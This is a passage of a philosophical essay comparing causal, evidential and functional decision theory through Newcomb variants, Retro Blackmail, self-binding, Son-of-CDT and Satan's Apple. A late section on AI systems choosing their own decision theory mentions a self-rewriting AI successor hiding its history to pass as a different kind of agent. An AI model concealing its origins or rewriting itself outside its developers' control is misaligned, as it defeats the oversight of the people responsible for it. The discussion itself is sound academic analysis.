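CDT treats rewriting at time t as an act like any other, and ranks the possible rewrites by what each would cause. A rewrite affects the world through what the successor does, and through what other people do once they learn what the successor would do. If nobody cares how the successor reaches its choices, two procedures that implement the same policy have the same effects. The agent can then simply rank policies. At time t it installs the policy π with the highest value of

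Σ P_t(o | do(install π at t)) × U(o)

where P_t stands for the agent's beliefs at t. The agent doesn't need to know which problems lie ahead or to write a special rule for Newcomb's problem, as Yudkowsky notes. It can install the formula and leave the successor to apply it.

FDT also has a version for policies, which chooses the π with the highest value of

Σ P(o | do(F = π)) × U(o)

Here F = π means that the agent's decision procedure returns, for every observation, the act that π assigns to it.

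The formulas differ in what they change. Installing π is a physical event, so anything it doesn't cause keeps its old probability. Setting F to π changes the procedure's output wherever anyone computes it, including in the mind of a predictor who studied the agent long before t.

They also differ in the beliefs they use. P_t includes everything the agent has learned by t, whereas FDT's P is the agent's prior. This matters when both boxes are transparent. If a causal agent rewrites itself before the predictor examines it, its successor will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million, as an updateless agent would. If the causal agent can first rewrite itself only after seeing the million, its successor will take both boxes.

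MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as updatelessness combined with a different notion of causality. In those terms, the rewrite makes the causal agent updateless about everything it will observe after t, but leaves its notion of causality unchanged.

The two formulas recommend the same policy if every relevant prediction and copy is an effect of the rewrite and the agent has not yet observed anything that matters. They also agree in the smoking lesion problem, where nothing responds to the agent's policy. Son-of-CDT smokes in that problem, as CDT and FDT do.

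### Why the clock is a poor guide

Yudkowsky imagines a causal agent that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am. It would want its successor to one-box if the predictor scanned its brain after 7am, and to two-box if the scan came earlier. He summarises this successor, Son-of-CDT, as logical decision theory for correlations formed after 7am and CDT for those formed before. The summary is useful but approximate, because CDT is about causes, and the time of day is only a rough guide to those.

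Suppose that a predictor scans the agent at 6am and the agent rewrites itself at 7am. At 9am the predictor uses the scan to work out how the agent will have rewritten itself and what the successor will do, and then fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. Although she makes this prediction after the rewrite, the rewrite has no effect on it. By causal reasoning, the scan would have contained the same information whatever the agent had written at 7am, so the agent writes a successor that two-boxes. If the predictor instead relies on a new scan taken at 8am, the rewrite can affect her prediction, so the agent writes a successor that one-boxes. Her prediction may be equally accurate in both cases, since she can foresee the rewrite from the earlier scan.

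A correlation can also form after 7am without being an effect of the rewrite. Suppose two causal agents who have never met rewrite themselves at 7am. At noon, both take the same course in bargaining, and from then on they reason alike about prisoner's dilemmas. Neither agent's rewrite affected how the other reasons. At 7am, each would have calculated that a policy of cooperating with such a stranger would lower its payoff by 1 and bring nothing in return. Their successors therefore defect against each other, even though the correlation formed after the rewrite.

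Arbital's short wiki article *Son of CDT* more accurately describes Son-of-CDT as acting as if it controls only things that are both logically correlated with its acts and causally downstream of its creation.

| Situation | Son-of-CDT written at 7am | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb predictor uses an 8am scan | One-boxes | One-boxes |
| Newcomb predictor uses a 6am scan at 9am | Two-boxes | One-boxes |
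| Prisoner's dilemma with a clone made at 8am | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a clone made at 6am | Defects | Cooperates |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a stranger who came to reason alike at noon | Defects | Cooperates |

The clone made at 6am also gets to rewrite itself at 7am, and it writes the same successor. The two successors still defect against each other, for the same reason as the two causal agents at t = 3.

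Some predictors use evidence that was fixed before the agent could rewrite itself. Cooper and colleagues mention one who bases the prediction on the agent's DNA at birth. A causal agent would never rewrite itself to one-box against such a predictor, because doing so could not affect the prediction.

The dividing line also does not move when the successor builds further agents. According to Arbital, all of them will care whether a predictor's knowledge is downstream of the moment the original causal agent first wrote code. Suppose a Son-of-CDT written at 7am builds another agent at noon. If it moved the line to noon, the new agent would two-box against a predictor who had used an 8am scan. The policy installed at 7am calls for one-boxing in that case, so the Son-of-CDT keeps the line at 7am.

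A causal agent that delays its rewrite can therefore lose money permanently, because no later rewrite can affect a scan that a predictor has already taken.

### The exception clause

Son-of-CDT in effect has an exception clause that tells it to two-box if the prediction was based on its code from before the rewrite. In a 2009 online discussion, Yudkowsky argued that a causal agent would include this clause, while an opponent saw no causal reason to include it.

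Yudkowsky argues that if the predictor has already read the old code, then by causal reasoning nothing the agent writes now can affect whether the opaque box will be full. A successor with the clause will take both boxes and expect $1,000 more from each such predictor than a successor without it.

His opponent replied that at 7am the agent is choosing between two algorithms, one with the clause and one without, rather than between boxes. A predictor who read the code at 6:59 will have foreseen which algorithm it picks. If the agent leaves the clause out, the predictor will have foreseen one-boxing and the million will be in the box. On this view, the agent has no reason to write an exception that will cost it the million.

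Yudkowsky answered that a causal agent can't reason like this, because that would mean treating what the predictor learned at 6:59 as depending on what the agent writes at 7:00. An agent that accepted such reasoning would one-box without rewriting itself. He seems to be right, since his opponent's argument is the usual case for one-boxing, applied to the choice of code instead of boxes.

The opponent then suggested that he or she and Yudkowsky had been making different assumptions about self-modification, which CDT in its usual form doesn't cover. Yudkowsky had assumed that the old procedure may dictate the new one's individual decisions. The opponent had assumed that the old procedure may only choose the new one, which must then be left to make its own decisions. The opponent granted that Yudkowsky's assumption was arguably truer to the spirit of CDT, but they didn't settle the matter.

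The choice of assumption affects what the causal agent installs. Suppose it can choose only between CDT and FDT, and cannot add clauses to either. Compared with keeping CDT, adopting FDT gains $979,000 each time a predictor uses a scan taken after the rewrite, and loses $1,000 each time a predictor uses an older one. The agent therefore adopts FDT if it expects more than one new scan for every 979 old ones, and keeps CDT if it expects fewer.

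Restricting the options can lead a causal agent to adopt plain FDT, but only because the agent can't choose a better policy. This doesn't show that CDT favours leaving the clause out. If the agent may install any policy, it can get the $979,000 from each new scan and the extra $1,000 from each old one.

In practice, the clause might still not be worth including, because the successor may misjudge which scan a prediction is based on. If it treats a new scan as an old one and the predictor foresees this, the successor loses $979,000 on average, as much as it gains from using the clause correctly 979 times.

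### Would a causal agent simply build a logical decision theorist?

A later critic objected that a causal agent would have no use for a hybrid. The critic considered a causal agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. It can keep control, hand over to a hybrid successor with the exception clause, or hand over to a plain logical decision theorist. The critic argued that the logical successor would acquire the most resources, even from predictors whose information predates the handover, and so would make the most paperclips. The critic concluded that the causal agent should build this successor, since it could not get that result any other way. The critic accepted that a causal agent would never bind itself in this way, but thought that choosing a successor was a separate question.

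CDT doesn't distinguish between an agent rewriting itself and building a successor. An agent that can rewrite itself freely is in effect a series of agents, each choosing the next, and whether the new code runs in the old machine or a new one doesn't affect the causal calculation. If the predictor's information predates the handover, building a logical successor doesn't cause the million to be in the box. For the same reason, the causal agent in Retro Blackmail turns down its chance to bind itself.

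When others raised this point, the critic acknowledged having assumed that starting a successor would make the predictor forecast again. If it does, a causal agent has good reason to build a successor that one-boxes. But the handover then causes the new forecast, so a successor with the exception clause would one-box too.

### How the environment shapes the successor

The general rule assumes that nobody cares how the successor reaches its choices. Yudkowsky describes two characters who do care. Omicron hits CDT agents on the head with a sledgehammer, whatever they choose. Upsilon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only for agents that one-box because they always take the first option in alphabetical order.

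A causal agent that expects to meet Omicron has a reason to abandon CDT even if it never faces a prediction. If it expects Upsilon to examine it after the rewrite, it can gain a million dollars by installing alphabetical decision theory. An FDT agent would get nothing from Upsilon by one-boxing, because it would not be choosing by alphabetical order. Alphabetical decision theory has drawbacks elsewhere. For example, an agent using it would choose arsenic over bread because "arsenic" comes first alphabetically. The causal agent would therefore prefer a successor that follows alphabetical order only when facing Upsilon, provided that Upsilon rewards such agents.

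Proponents of FDT call a problem fair if the agent's algorithm affects the outcome only through how the agent is disposed to behave. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, but Upsilon's is not. Son-of-CDT can be described as FDT with an exception clause only if the agent expects fair problems. A causal agent choosing its successor has no reason to ignore unfair problems, and weighs each problem by its probability and its stakes.

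Yudkowsky describes Son-of-CDT as a particular algorithm on which causal agents should converge. Another critic answered that it could be almost anything, depending on which adversaries the agent is likely to meet. Both are partly right. Every causal agent uses the same formula to choose its successor, but the formula includes the agent's beliefs about the future, so two causal agents with different expectations can install very different policies.

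Some causal agents wouldn't rewrite themselves. Suppose an agent thinks it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever facing Newcomb's problem with a predictor who scans it after the rewrite, and expects no other problem in which a rewrite would help. Rewriting itself is then worth $979, so the agent will keep CDT if the rewrite costs more than that.

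## Does binding still help once the predictor has its information?

A causal agent gains nothing by rewriting itself if the predictor relies on information from before the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein devised Retro Blackmail to show how much the agent can lose this way. It resembles Counterfactual Blackmail, except that the researcher has a copy of the AI's original source code, and the AI can rewrite itself after she obtains the copy but before she decides whether to release the virus.

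The stakes are the same. The AI and the researcher each lose $150 million if the virus goes off, and stopping it costs the AI $100 million. The researcher knows the AI will have its chance to rewrite itself, so she has to predict from the original code what it will do with that chance. Suppose she always gets this right.

The rewrite would make the AI refuse every such demand. If the original code would accept the rewrite, the researcher can see this and does not release the virus, so the AI loses nothing. If the original code would decline it, she releases the virus and the AI pays her $100 million.

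### Why a causal agent declines

The researcher's forecast depends on what Soares and Fallenstein call an "instance" of the agent, which she derives from the original code. Nothing the agent does now has any causal influence on this instance. A causal agent therefore sees two possibilities, and it regards both as outside its control:

| | Instance accepts, so there is no virus | Instance declines, so there is a virus |
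|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts the rewrite | $0 | −$150 million |
| Agent declines the rewrite | $0 | −$100 million |

If the instance accepts, the agent's own choice makes no difference. If the instance declines, accepting costs the agent an extra $50 million, because it can no longer pay the ransom. Declining is never worse and is sometimes better, so the agent declines. The instance reasons the same way and declines too, and the researcher releases the virus.

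The agent would even pay to avoid the rewrite. If it assigns probability q to the instance declining, avoiding the rewrite is worth q × $50 million to it. Soares and Fallenstein note that q can consistently be 1, and say the agent would then pay $49 million, just below the break-even point. An agent that knows it reasons causally and that the instance has the same code has good reason to put q near 1. If it pays the $49 million and then the ransom, it has lost $149 million, almost as much as the virus would have cost it.

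The agent is indifferent only if it is certain that the instance accepts. It could then accept the rewrite without violating CDT, and the researcher would leave it alone. But if the agent thinks there is even a 1% chance that the instance declines, it would pay up to $500,000 to avoid the rewrite.

Soares and Fallenstein say that the agent would have declined to rewrite itself even before the researcher got hold of the code. If she is going to find the original version on an old backup, a rewrite made before the theft doesn't change what she reads. Such a rewrite counts as early binding, because she doesn't have her information yet, but it helps no more than binding oneself before a predictor measures one's blood pressure. From the moment the agent first runs, it has no causal influence over what its original code would do.

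Making the agent updateless doesn't solve the problem either. Soares and Fallenstein consider a version of CDT that picks its policy before looking at whether there is a virus. It refuses to pay in Counterfactual Blackmail but pays in Retro Blackmail, because it still treats the instance as causally separate from itself. (The updateless CDT that MacDermott and colleagues describe goes further, since it counts the prediction as an effect of the agent's decision rule.)

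### Why a functional agent accepts

A functional agent treats the instance as another run of its own decision procedure. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper that presents FDT, calls this connection "subjunctive dependence". Two systems that implement the same mathematical function logically must give the same result, and they would still match if that result were different. The functional agent therefore considers only two outcomes. Either it and the instance both accept the rewrite, and it loses nothing, or both decline. It accepts, but it wouldn't pay for the rewrite because it would refuse the demand anyway.

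Soares and Fallenstein work through the same case for updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, but don't let the agent rewrite itself. Their agent lists the possible results from best to worst: losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. Starting with the best, it looks for a mathematical proof that one of its policies would lead to that result. It finds no proof that paying leads to losing nothing, because the researcher blackmails agents that pay. It does find a proof for refusing, because the instance would also refuse and the researcher would keep the virus to herself, so the agent refuses.

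This procedure defines the best policy, but nobody could run it as a program, since no computer can determine in general whether a statement has a proof. It also gives wrong answers about certain other agents. If a program always refuses, for example, one can prove that it doesn't pay. In logic a false assumption implies anything, so one can also prove "if it pays, it loses nothing", and the procedure may then output paying as the program's best policy. Soares and Fallenstein explain that this error doesn't arise when the procedure evaluates itself, but they still regard the general question of what would happen if an algorithm gave a different output as unsolved. The functional agent's answer in Retro Blackmail is easy to see, but it depends on this kind of reasoning.

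Soares and Fallenstein accept the causal answer when someone else rewrites the agent's code. If a machine has copied an agent, and programmers can change the original's code before it plays the prisoner's dilemma against the copy, they should make the original defect. The programmers' decision isn't an output of the code that the two agents share, so it doesn't affect what the copy does.

The same holds for blackmail. Suppose that after the theft, the developers of a causal AI make it refuse all demands, and that the researcher couldn't have foreseen this from the AI's code. She releases the virus, and the AI loses $150 million instead of $100 million. Late binding can help, even by FDT's standards, only if the predictor's information reflects whatever makes the decision to bind.

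### Three cut-offs

Meacham describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. A causal agent that could bind itself at any moment of its life would still be too late to influence the prediction, so it takes both boxes and can expect only the $1,000. An evidential agent takes one box and usually gets the million. If both boxes are transparent, the evidential agent has to bind itself, but it can do so at any time before it looks.

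A functional agent does equally well if the predictor modelled its decision procedure. Meacham doesn't say how the predictor reached her forecast. If the predictor based it on the parents' income, a functional agent has no more reason than a causal agent to leave the $1,000 behind.

The three theories therefore stop recommending binding at different points, as the transparent problem shows. Suppose again that the examination is on Monday and the agent sees the boxes on Thursday. On some day that week, somebody offers the agent a device that will make it leave the $1,000 if the million is there. The predictor can tell from the examination whether the agent will accept the device, and she is right 99% of the time about both agents that accept and agents that decline.

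| When the offer comes | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday, before the examination | Pays up to $979,010 for the device | Pays up to $979,010 for the device | Accepts it free |
| Tuesday, after the examination | Pays up to $10 to avoid it | Pays up to $979,010 for the device | Accepts it free |
| Thursday, after seeing the million | Pays up to $1,000 to avoid it | Pays up to $1,000 to avoid it | Accepts it free |

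Binding stops helping a causal agent once it can no longer affect the prediction. On Tuesday the agent expects to decline the device, so it thinks there is a 1% chance that the million will be there. The device would cost it $1,000 if the million is there and nothing otherwise, or $10 on average.

Binding stops helping an evidential agent once the agent learns what was predicted. On Tuesday, accepting the device is still strong evidence that the million is there. By Thursday the agent has already seen the million, so the device can only leave it $1,000 worse off.

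An agent need not look in the boxes to reach the point where binding no longer helps. The graduate student in Neal's example can work out the prediction from what she knows about the predictor's method, and she then gains nothing by binding herself. Agents that know their own inclinations very well also reach this point early. If an evidential agent already knows on Tuesday how it is inclined to respond to the offer, it learns nothing more about the prediction from its response. This is the refined evidential agent of the tickle defence, and binding stops helping it at the examination, just as it does for a causal agent.

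A functional agent has the same reason to keep the $1,000 commitment on Thursday as on Sunday, even once the predictor has its information. The device only makes the agent do what it would have done anyway.

### Does EDT fail for similar reasons?

Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT has a similar instability "for similar reasons", but they don't work out a case, and Retro Blackmail isn't one. Before an evidential agent has heard whether there is a virus, accepting the rewrite is evidence that the instance also accepts and that the researcher will leave the agent alone, while declining is evidence that it will have to pay $100 million. So it accepts, and would pay up to $100 million for the rewrite. If it gets the chance only after the virus is out, it will pay up to $50 million to avoid the rewrite.

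Evidential Blackmail works the same way. Even after the researcher has stolen its code, an evidential agent can benefit from binding itself to refuse, if it does so before her message arrives. This is because she can foresee the commitment from the code.

In a footnote, Meacham gives a variant that comes closer to what Soares and Fallenstein need, in which the agent's initial beliefs include the contents of the boxes. If the agent has always been certain that the opaque box is empty, one-boxing has always been worth nothing to it and two-boxing $1,000. It never lacked this information, so it never could have gained from binding itself. An evidential agent therefore takes both boxes, just as a causal agent does when the prediction was made before its birth.

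The remark is therefore right about the general pattern. A causal agent loses the benefits of binding as it becomes able to causally influence less of what matters, and an evidential agent loses them as it learns more. Each would like to bind itself now to avoid losing more opportunities, but neither wants to bind itself in a way that would recover those it has already lost.

Causal and evidential agents are less alike in who could exploit them. A blackmailer can exploit a causal agent by obtaining an old copy of its code, and the agent may have no way to prevent this. To exploit an evidential agent, the blackmailer must get the relevant news to it before it binds itself. An evidential agent that binds itself as soon as it starts running is vulnerable only through what it already knew then.

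Meacham also denies that his variant counts against EDT. An evidential agent about to face two transparent boxes can foresee that it would do better to take only one, yet it will take both, which is awkward for EDT. In the variant, the agent never expects one-boxing to make it rich, so its choice doesn't conflict with its expectations.

A critic could judge the agent by objective chances instead of by its own expectations. If the predictor uses a chance process that succeeds 99.9% of the time, committed one-boxers have a much higher expected payoff by that measure than the evidential agent. Meacham replies that if the agent doesn't know the chances, the example only exploits its ignorance, and that if it does know them, its initial certainty about the boxes violates something like the Principal Principle, which requires an agent's degrees of belief to match the chances as it understands them.

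This reply seems right about a belief the agent holds without evidence, but it is less convincing if the agent starts out with evidence. Developers could put a true report about the boxes into an AI system's memory before they first switch it on. Once the system knows what is in the boxes, it has no reason to go by the chances, just as someone who knows how a coin landed has no reason to keep giving heads a probability of 50%. It would then take both boxes without making any mistake about probability.

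A functional agent may do better even in this case. If it knows that the predictor filled or emptied the box by modelling its decision procedure, then changing the procedure's output in its calculation also changes the box's contents in that calculation, even though it began certain of what they were. An evidential agent can only condition on its act, and conditioning can't raise the probability of a full box once that probability is zero.

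### The causal theorist's reply

A causal decision theorist can reply that late binding to one-box throws away $1,000. In the opaque problem, Monday's examination has already determined whether the box will contain a million dollars, so an agent that accepts the device on Tuesday gives up the $1,000 either way. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, makes this point about transparent boxes, arguing that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though one-boxers usually end up richer.

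The same reply applies to Retro Blackmail, where the sum is $50 million. The reply is correct about what the agent's decision causes. If the agent binds early, the causal theorist has no reason to make this reply, because the decision to bind is then one of the causes of the prediction.

In an exchange with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Soares denied that functional agents pass up a guaranteed gain. In his view, a causal agent counts $1,000 that it could never have collected, because it compares its options as though it could take both boxes and find the million. That can't happen if the predictor has reasoned correctly about the agent.

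Soares suggests handling imperfect predictors by splitting the problem into two cases. One can treat a predictor who is right 99% of the time as one who reasons correctly about the agent 98% of the time and tosses a coin the other 2%. When she tosses a coin, every theory agrees that the late device costs $1,000. When she reasons correctly, a functional agent expects $1,000,000 with the device and $1,000 without it. By FDT's standards the device therefore makes a difference of

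0.98 × $999,000 − 0.02 × $1,000 = $979,000

compared with remaining free and taking both boxes. This is what the device was worth to a causal agent on Sunday.

Carlsmith doubted that one can always split a predictor's accuracy in this way, and Soares agreed that it works only in simple problems where it doesn't matter why the predictor was right. It does work in Newcomb's problem, where it isolates the disagreement. A causal agent disputes only the 98% case. It accepts that agents with the device will usually find the million, but says each would have had $1,000 more without the device. The functional agent answers that without the device it would have found the box empty. The two agents agree about how often each combination of choice and contents occurs, so observing more people play the game wouldn't settle the dispute.

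### What if the agent might be the simulation?

So far, the agent has known that it isn't a simulation. If it doesn't know this, a causal agent can have a reason to bind itself even when the predictor already seems to have its information. Suppose the researcher makes her forecast by running the original code with the same memories and surroundings as the real AI. The simulated AI then considers the same offer of a rewrite, and neither it nor the real AI can tell which one it is.

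Suppose both want to save the real AI money. Let s be the agent's probability that it is the instance, and suppose it expects its counterpart to decline the rewrite. If it is the instance, accepting causes the researcher to hold back the virus and saves the real AI $100 million. If it is the real AI, accepting costs $50 million. A causal agent therefore accepts if

s × $100 million > (1 − s) × $50 million

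which is true whenever s is above one third. If it expects its counterpart to accept, it has a reason to accept at any s above zero, because accepting then costs the real AI nothing. In the opaque Newcomb problem, the agent needs even less doubt about its identity. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and costs $1,000 if it isn't, so a probability of about 0.1% is enough.

In this argument, the agent binds itself because it may be the simulation. The simulation's choice is the predictor's information, so she doesn't have that information yet when the simulation binds itself. The argument therefore doesn't change CDT's cut-off or show that binding helps a causal agent after the predictor has her information.

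Carlsmith thinks that one should take one box, but he rejects this way of reconciling one-boxing with CDT because the simulation may not care about the real agent's money. It may care only about what happens to itself, and expect the predictor to shut it down as soon as it has chosen. Such an agent gains nothing by binding itself if it is the simulation, and loses money if it is the real one, so under CDT it should decline. Objecting that the simulation ought to care about its original is a criticism of the agent's values, which decision theories generally take as given.

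Carlsmith also observes that predictors needn't simulate anybody. They might use the agent's genes or the past behaviour of similar people. A predictor who does run a simulation has to keep it from finding out that it is one, since it may then choose differently from the original. The researcher in Retro Blackmail could avoid this problem by studying the code without running it, because there would be no simulated AI for the real one to mistake itself for.

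He adds that doubts about his identity don't explain why he finds one-boxing convincing. He imagines playing Newcomb's problem many times with play money, and finding the opaque box full whenever he takes it alone and empty whenever he takes both. When he then plays for real money, he would expect the pattern to continue, even if he had never considered that he might be a simulation.

Soares distinguishes between a whole person and the part of that person that makes a particular decision. A predictor might be able to tell whether someone would take one box without knowing what picture they would draw on a whiteboard. She would need to model only the part that deals with simple choices about money. Her model doesn't include the whole person, with all their memories and sensations, so that person has little reason to suspect that they are the simulation.

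Soares compares this to two people who use separate calculators to check whether 7 divides 1331. The first uses the answer to decide on a bet. The second needs it later, as a step in a longer calculation. It would be odd to say that the longer calculation caused the first person's bet, but the same arithmetic determined both results. Similarly, Soares says that he himself can't control the past, but his decision procedure can control whatever comes after any of the places where it runs. If a predictor runs the procedure before he is born, it can affect what she puts in the box.

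This gives a functional agent a reason to accept late binding even when it has no doubt about who it is, but it also limits when late binding helps. The predictor may have modelled the part of a person that handles simple choices, while the decision to bind comes from something else, such as months of reading about decision theory. Soares grants that people still wavering between theories use much more of themselves in deciding.

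Suppose a predictor knows what committed causal and functional agents do but can't tell which theory an undecided agent will adopt. If she adopts FDT after the predictor has its information and binds herself to take one box, the forecast doesn't depend on that decision. If the predictor correctly predicts with probability r whether she will bind, then by FDT's standards late binding is worth (2r − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000 more than staying free and taking both boxes. At r = 50%, binding costs her $1,000, as a causal theorist would say. Under FDT, binding can help however late it happens, but only if the predictor's model includes whatever decides on the binding.

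### Can developers leave the choice of theory to an AI system?

Retro Blackmail was part of an argument about how to build AI systems. An intelligent system has reasons to improve how it makes decisions, and choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision. Developers might therefore hope to give a system an imperfect decision theory and let it find a better one.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that self-improvement won't fix a system's decision theory by default. They say that a system's "optimization target" consists of its preferences and its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. A self-improving system gets better at reaching its present target but has no reason to replace it. A causal system therefore turns into Son-of-CDT, which anyone with the original code can still blackmail. So in their view, developers have to give a system both the right preferences and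 a satisfactory way of evaluating the acts it doesn't perform.

Yudkowsky draws the same conclusion. He says decision theory has several fixed points, meaning procedures that a system would keep once it had them, and that CDT evolves into the "weirder" Son-of-CDT rather than FDT. He compares this to values. A system can become more competent without acquiring the values its developers wanted, and the same may be true of their preferred decision theory.

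One critic doubted that this matters for a system that already has the right values. The critic put the chance of a good outcome above 99% if people built an aligned superintelligence that followed CDT. The system would soon replace itself with something better, and the critic was willing to trust whatever it chose. If it was the first system of its kind, it could also stop anyone from building a rival that could exploit it. The critic added that a system unable to do this would not have made the future safe under any decision theory.

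Yudkowsky replied with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and, if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A rival that follows a logical decision theory could examine the causal system's original code and refuse any offer below $9.99. The causal system would offer $9.99, since one cent is better than nothing. It wouldn't build a successor that insisted on a fairer split, because it would expect the rival to keep refusing and the successor to lose the cent. As in Retro Blackmail, the system doesn't fix its weakness because it thinks doing so wouldn't change the other side's behaviour.

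The rival needs to know where the successor came from. The critic asked how the rival would decide which agents count as successors of a causal system, given that causal reasoners have existed for a long time. Another participant suggested that a successor could hide its history and pass for an agent that had never followed CDT. If this worked, the rival would have no reason to expect it to give in. Soares and Fallenstein's argument shows that self-improvement won't turn CDT into FDT, but how much harm this would do depends on whether capable rivals exist and what they can find out.

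Yudkowsky accepts that developers could probably use CDT in a first system built for a limited task, provided the system reasoned only about a narrow range of things and was not free to rewrite itself. He would still want the developers to understand the alternatives to CDT first, so that they knew which restrictions the system needed.

A system might also choose a decision theory without applying the one it already has. People who give up CDT usually do so because an argument persuades them, not because they have calculated that giving it up will cause good results. Soares and Fallenstein consider asking a system to work out which decision theory humans would have wanted with more time to think. Developers would then not have to complete the theory themselves, but they would first have to trust the system to make that one decision well. Soares and Fallenstein were not sure that anyone understood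 decision theory well enough even for this.

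## Does the ability to bind excuse a theory that does badly without it?

Causal and evidential agents both lose money they would have kept if they had bound themselves in time. A defender of either theory can blame these losses on the agent's situation instead of the theory. Arntzenius and colleagues make this defense for agents who face infinitely many decisions. They hold that in some situations rational people do badly because they cannot bind themselves, not because they are irrational.

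Meacham turns this remark into a general claim, which he calls the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He reports that the three authors confirmed this reading in correspondence.

The principle needs one restriction. A rule could require agents to maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and to minimise it if they can't. Only agents who can't bind themselves would do badly by following it, yet nobody would excuse it. Meacham suggests limiting the principle to rules whose advice depends only on the agent's current beliefs, its utilities and the acts available to it.

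### Satan's Apple

Satan cuts an apple in half, cuts the remaining half in half, and so on without end. He offers Eve the pieces one at a time, at ever shorter intervals, so that after two minutes he has offered her infinitely many. In Meacham's version, the utility of eating a piece equals its size, so the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. There is no penalty for taking finitely many pieces, but if Eve takes infinitely many, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden, which lowers her utility by 10.

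Suppose Eve believes that her decision about one piece neither influences her other decisions nor gives her any evidence about them. Taking the first piece then leaves her 1/2 better off whatever she does later, so under both CDT and EDT she should take it. The same reasoning applies to every other piece. She eats the whole apple, which is worth 1, and loses 10, for a total of −9. She would have had 0 if she had refused every piece and about 0.999 if she had stopped after ten.

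Eve can foresee all this, but that doesn't help her. If she plans to stop after a million pieces but is free to change her mind, she will find that the next piece is again pure gain.

If she can bind herself at the start, she can limit herself to the first million pieces and stay in the Garden. No number is best, since one more piece is always better, but any large number brings her close to 1. But the binding has to be perfect, because even tiny independent chances of a lapse would lose her the Garden, a point Arntzenius and colleagues credit to the philosopher Jamie Dreier. If she had a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece despite her commitment, she would take infinitely many with probability 1.

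Arntzenius and colleagues don't think Eve is irrational if she can't bind herself. They think decision theory is for evaluating individual choices, and that someone who makes each choice correctly is beyond criticism. They compare her to an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and cares only about Eve. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he serves her best by accepting piece 37. All the advisers reason this way and Eve loses the Garden, although none has made a mistake.

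They add that an evidential adviser might disagree. If he thinks the others are like him, refusing his piece is evidence that they will refuse theirs. Satan's Apple therefore harms an evidential Eve only if she regards her choices as evidentially independent, which Meacham stipulates, while it harms a causal Eve as long as her choices don't influence one another.

*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, a later paper on the case, compares Eve's position to that of someone with intransitive preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. People with such preferences will accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Eve is vulnerable in a similar way, although her preferences have no obvious defect.

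### The argument from wealth

One-boxers often ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Causal theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, so irrational people get rich. Meacham finds this reply unsatisfying because it shows only that causal decision theory is consistent. An evidential theorist will answer that if the predictor reliably rewards an act in advance, the act is rational.

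Some causal theorists have therefore looked for cases where evidential agents end up poor. In the transparent Newcomb problem, for example, evidential agents take both boxes and usually get only $1,000. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, concludes from this case that the wealth of evidential agents does not vindicate EDT, because their success doesn't generalise.

Arntzenius, in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory* (2008), adds a case in which causal agents do better than evidential ones. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each baseball game they play against the Red Sox. Before every game, the agent has to choose one of two bets:

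| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Just before the agent chooses, a perfect predictor of the games and of the agent's bets announces whether the agent will win. If an evidential agent hears that it will win, it prefers winning $2 on the Red Sox to winning $1 on the Yankees. If it hears that it will lose, it prefers losing $1 on the Red Sox to losing $2 on the Yankees, so it always bets on the Red Sox. Over ten games, it can expect to win once and lose nine times, which leaves it $7 down. A causal agent ignores the announcements because they have no effect on the games. It always bets on the Yankees and can expect to finish $7 up.

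If the evidential agent can bind itself before the first announcement, it will commit to betting on the Yankees. The commitment is worth $1.40 a game to it, or $14 over the series. It would pay just as much for earplugs, since it would bet on the Yankees anyway if it didn't hear the announcements.

Arntzenius assumes that the causal agent has no opinion about which bet it will make. This matters because an agent that knew it would bet on the Yankees and heard that it would lose could infer that the Red Sox were going to win. It would then bet on the Red Sox and win, so the announcement would be false. *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012) objects that the example is subtly incoherent and that this weakens it as an argument against EDT.

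Even if the example is coherent, the Binding Principle implies that it doesn't count against EDT. Evidential agents do badly in the betting case and the transparent Newcomb problem only if they can't bind themselves, so by the principle neither result counts against their theory. The principle doesn't excuse CDT when the predictor made her prediction before the agents were born, because causal agents then lose the million whether or not they can bind themselves. The argument from wealth therefore again favours EDT over CDT. This is awkward for Arntzenius and his co-authors, who defended agents like Eve as causal decision theorists. Arntzenius also can't consistently use both his betting case and the Binding Principle.

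A causal theorist can answer the argument from wealth without mentioning binding. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a fictional two-boxer conclude that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create in the long run, not how much they have. In *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, Weatherson (2024) argues that comparing wealth shows little, because for almost any two theories there are cases where the first does better on average and cases where the second does. He adds his own case, a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

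Weatherson's point seems right about a simple count of wins and losses. A more informative comparison requires deciding which cases should count. The Binding Principle is one way to decide, but it needs a better justification than that it excuses some theories' losses.

### Theories that recommend themselves

The philosopher Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision theory for a series of problems is itself a decision problem. One can therefore apply each theory to that choice, and a theory is self-recommending if it selects itself.

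Meacham makes this precise with complete plans, which specify what the agent would do in every decision it might face. Given an agent's beliefs and utilities, a theory is self-recommending if the plans its followers would carry out are among those it ranks highest.

He sets aside three kinds of failure that don't reflect badly on a theory:

- An agent knows that a coin landed heads but expects to forget this before it can bet. It would rank a plan of always betting on heads above following its theory with a faulty memory.
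- An agent that now values everyone's happiness expects to care only about money later, so it would prefer its future self not to act on its future values.
- An alcoholic ranks going to a bar and staying sober above staying at home, but expects to drink if she goes.

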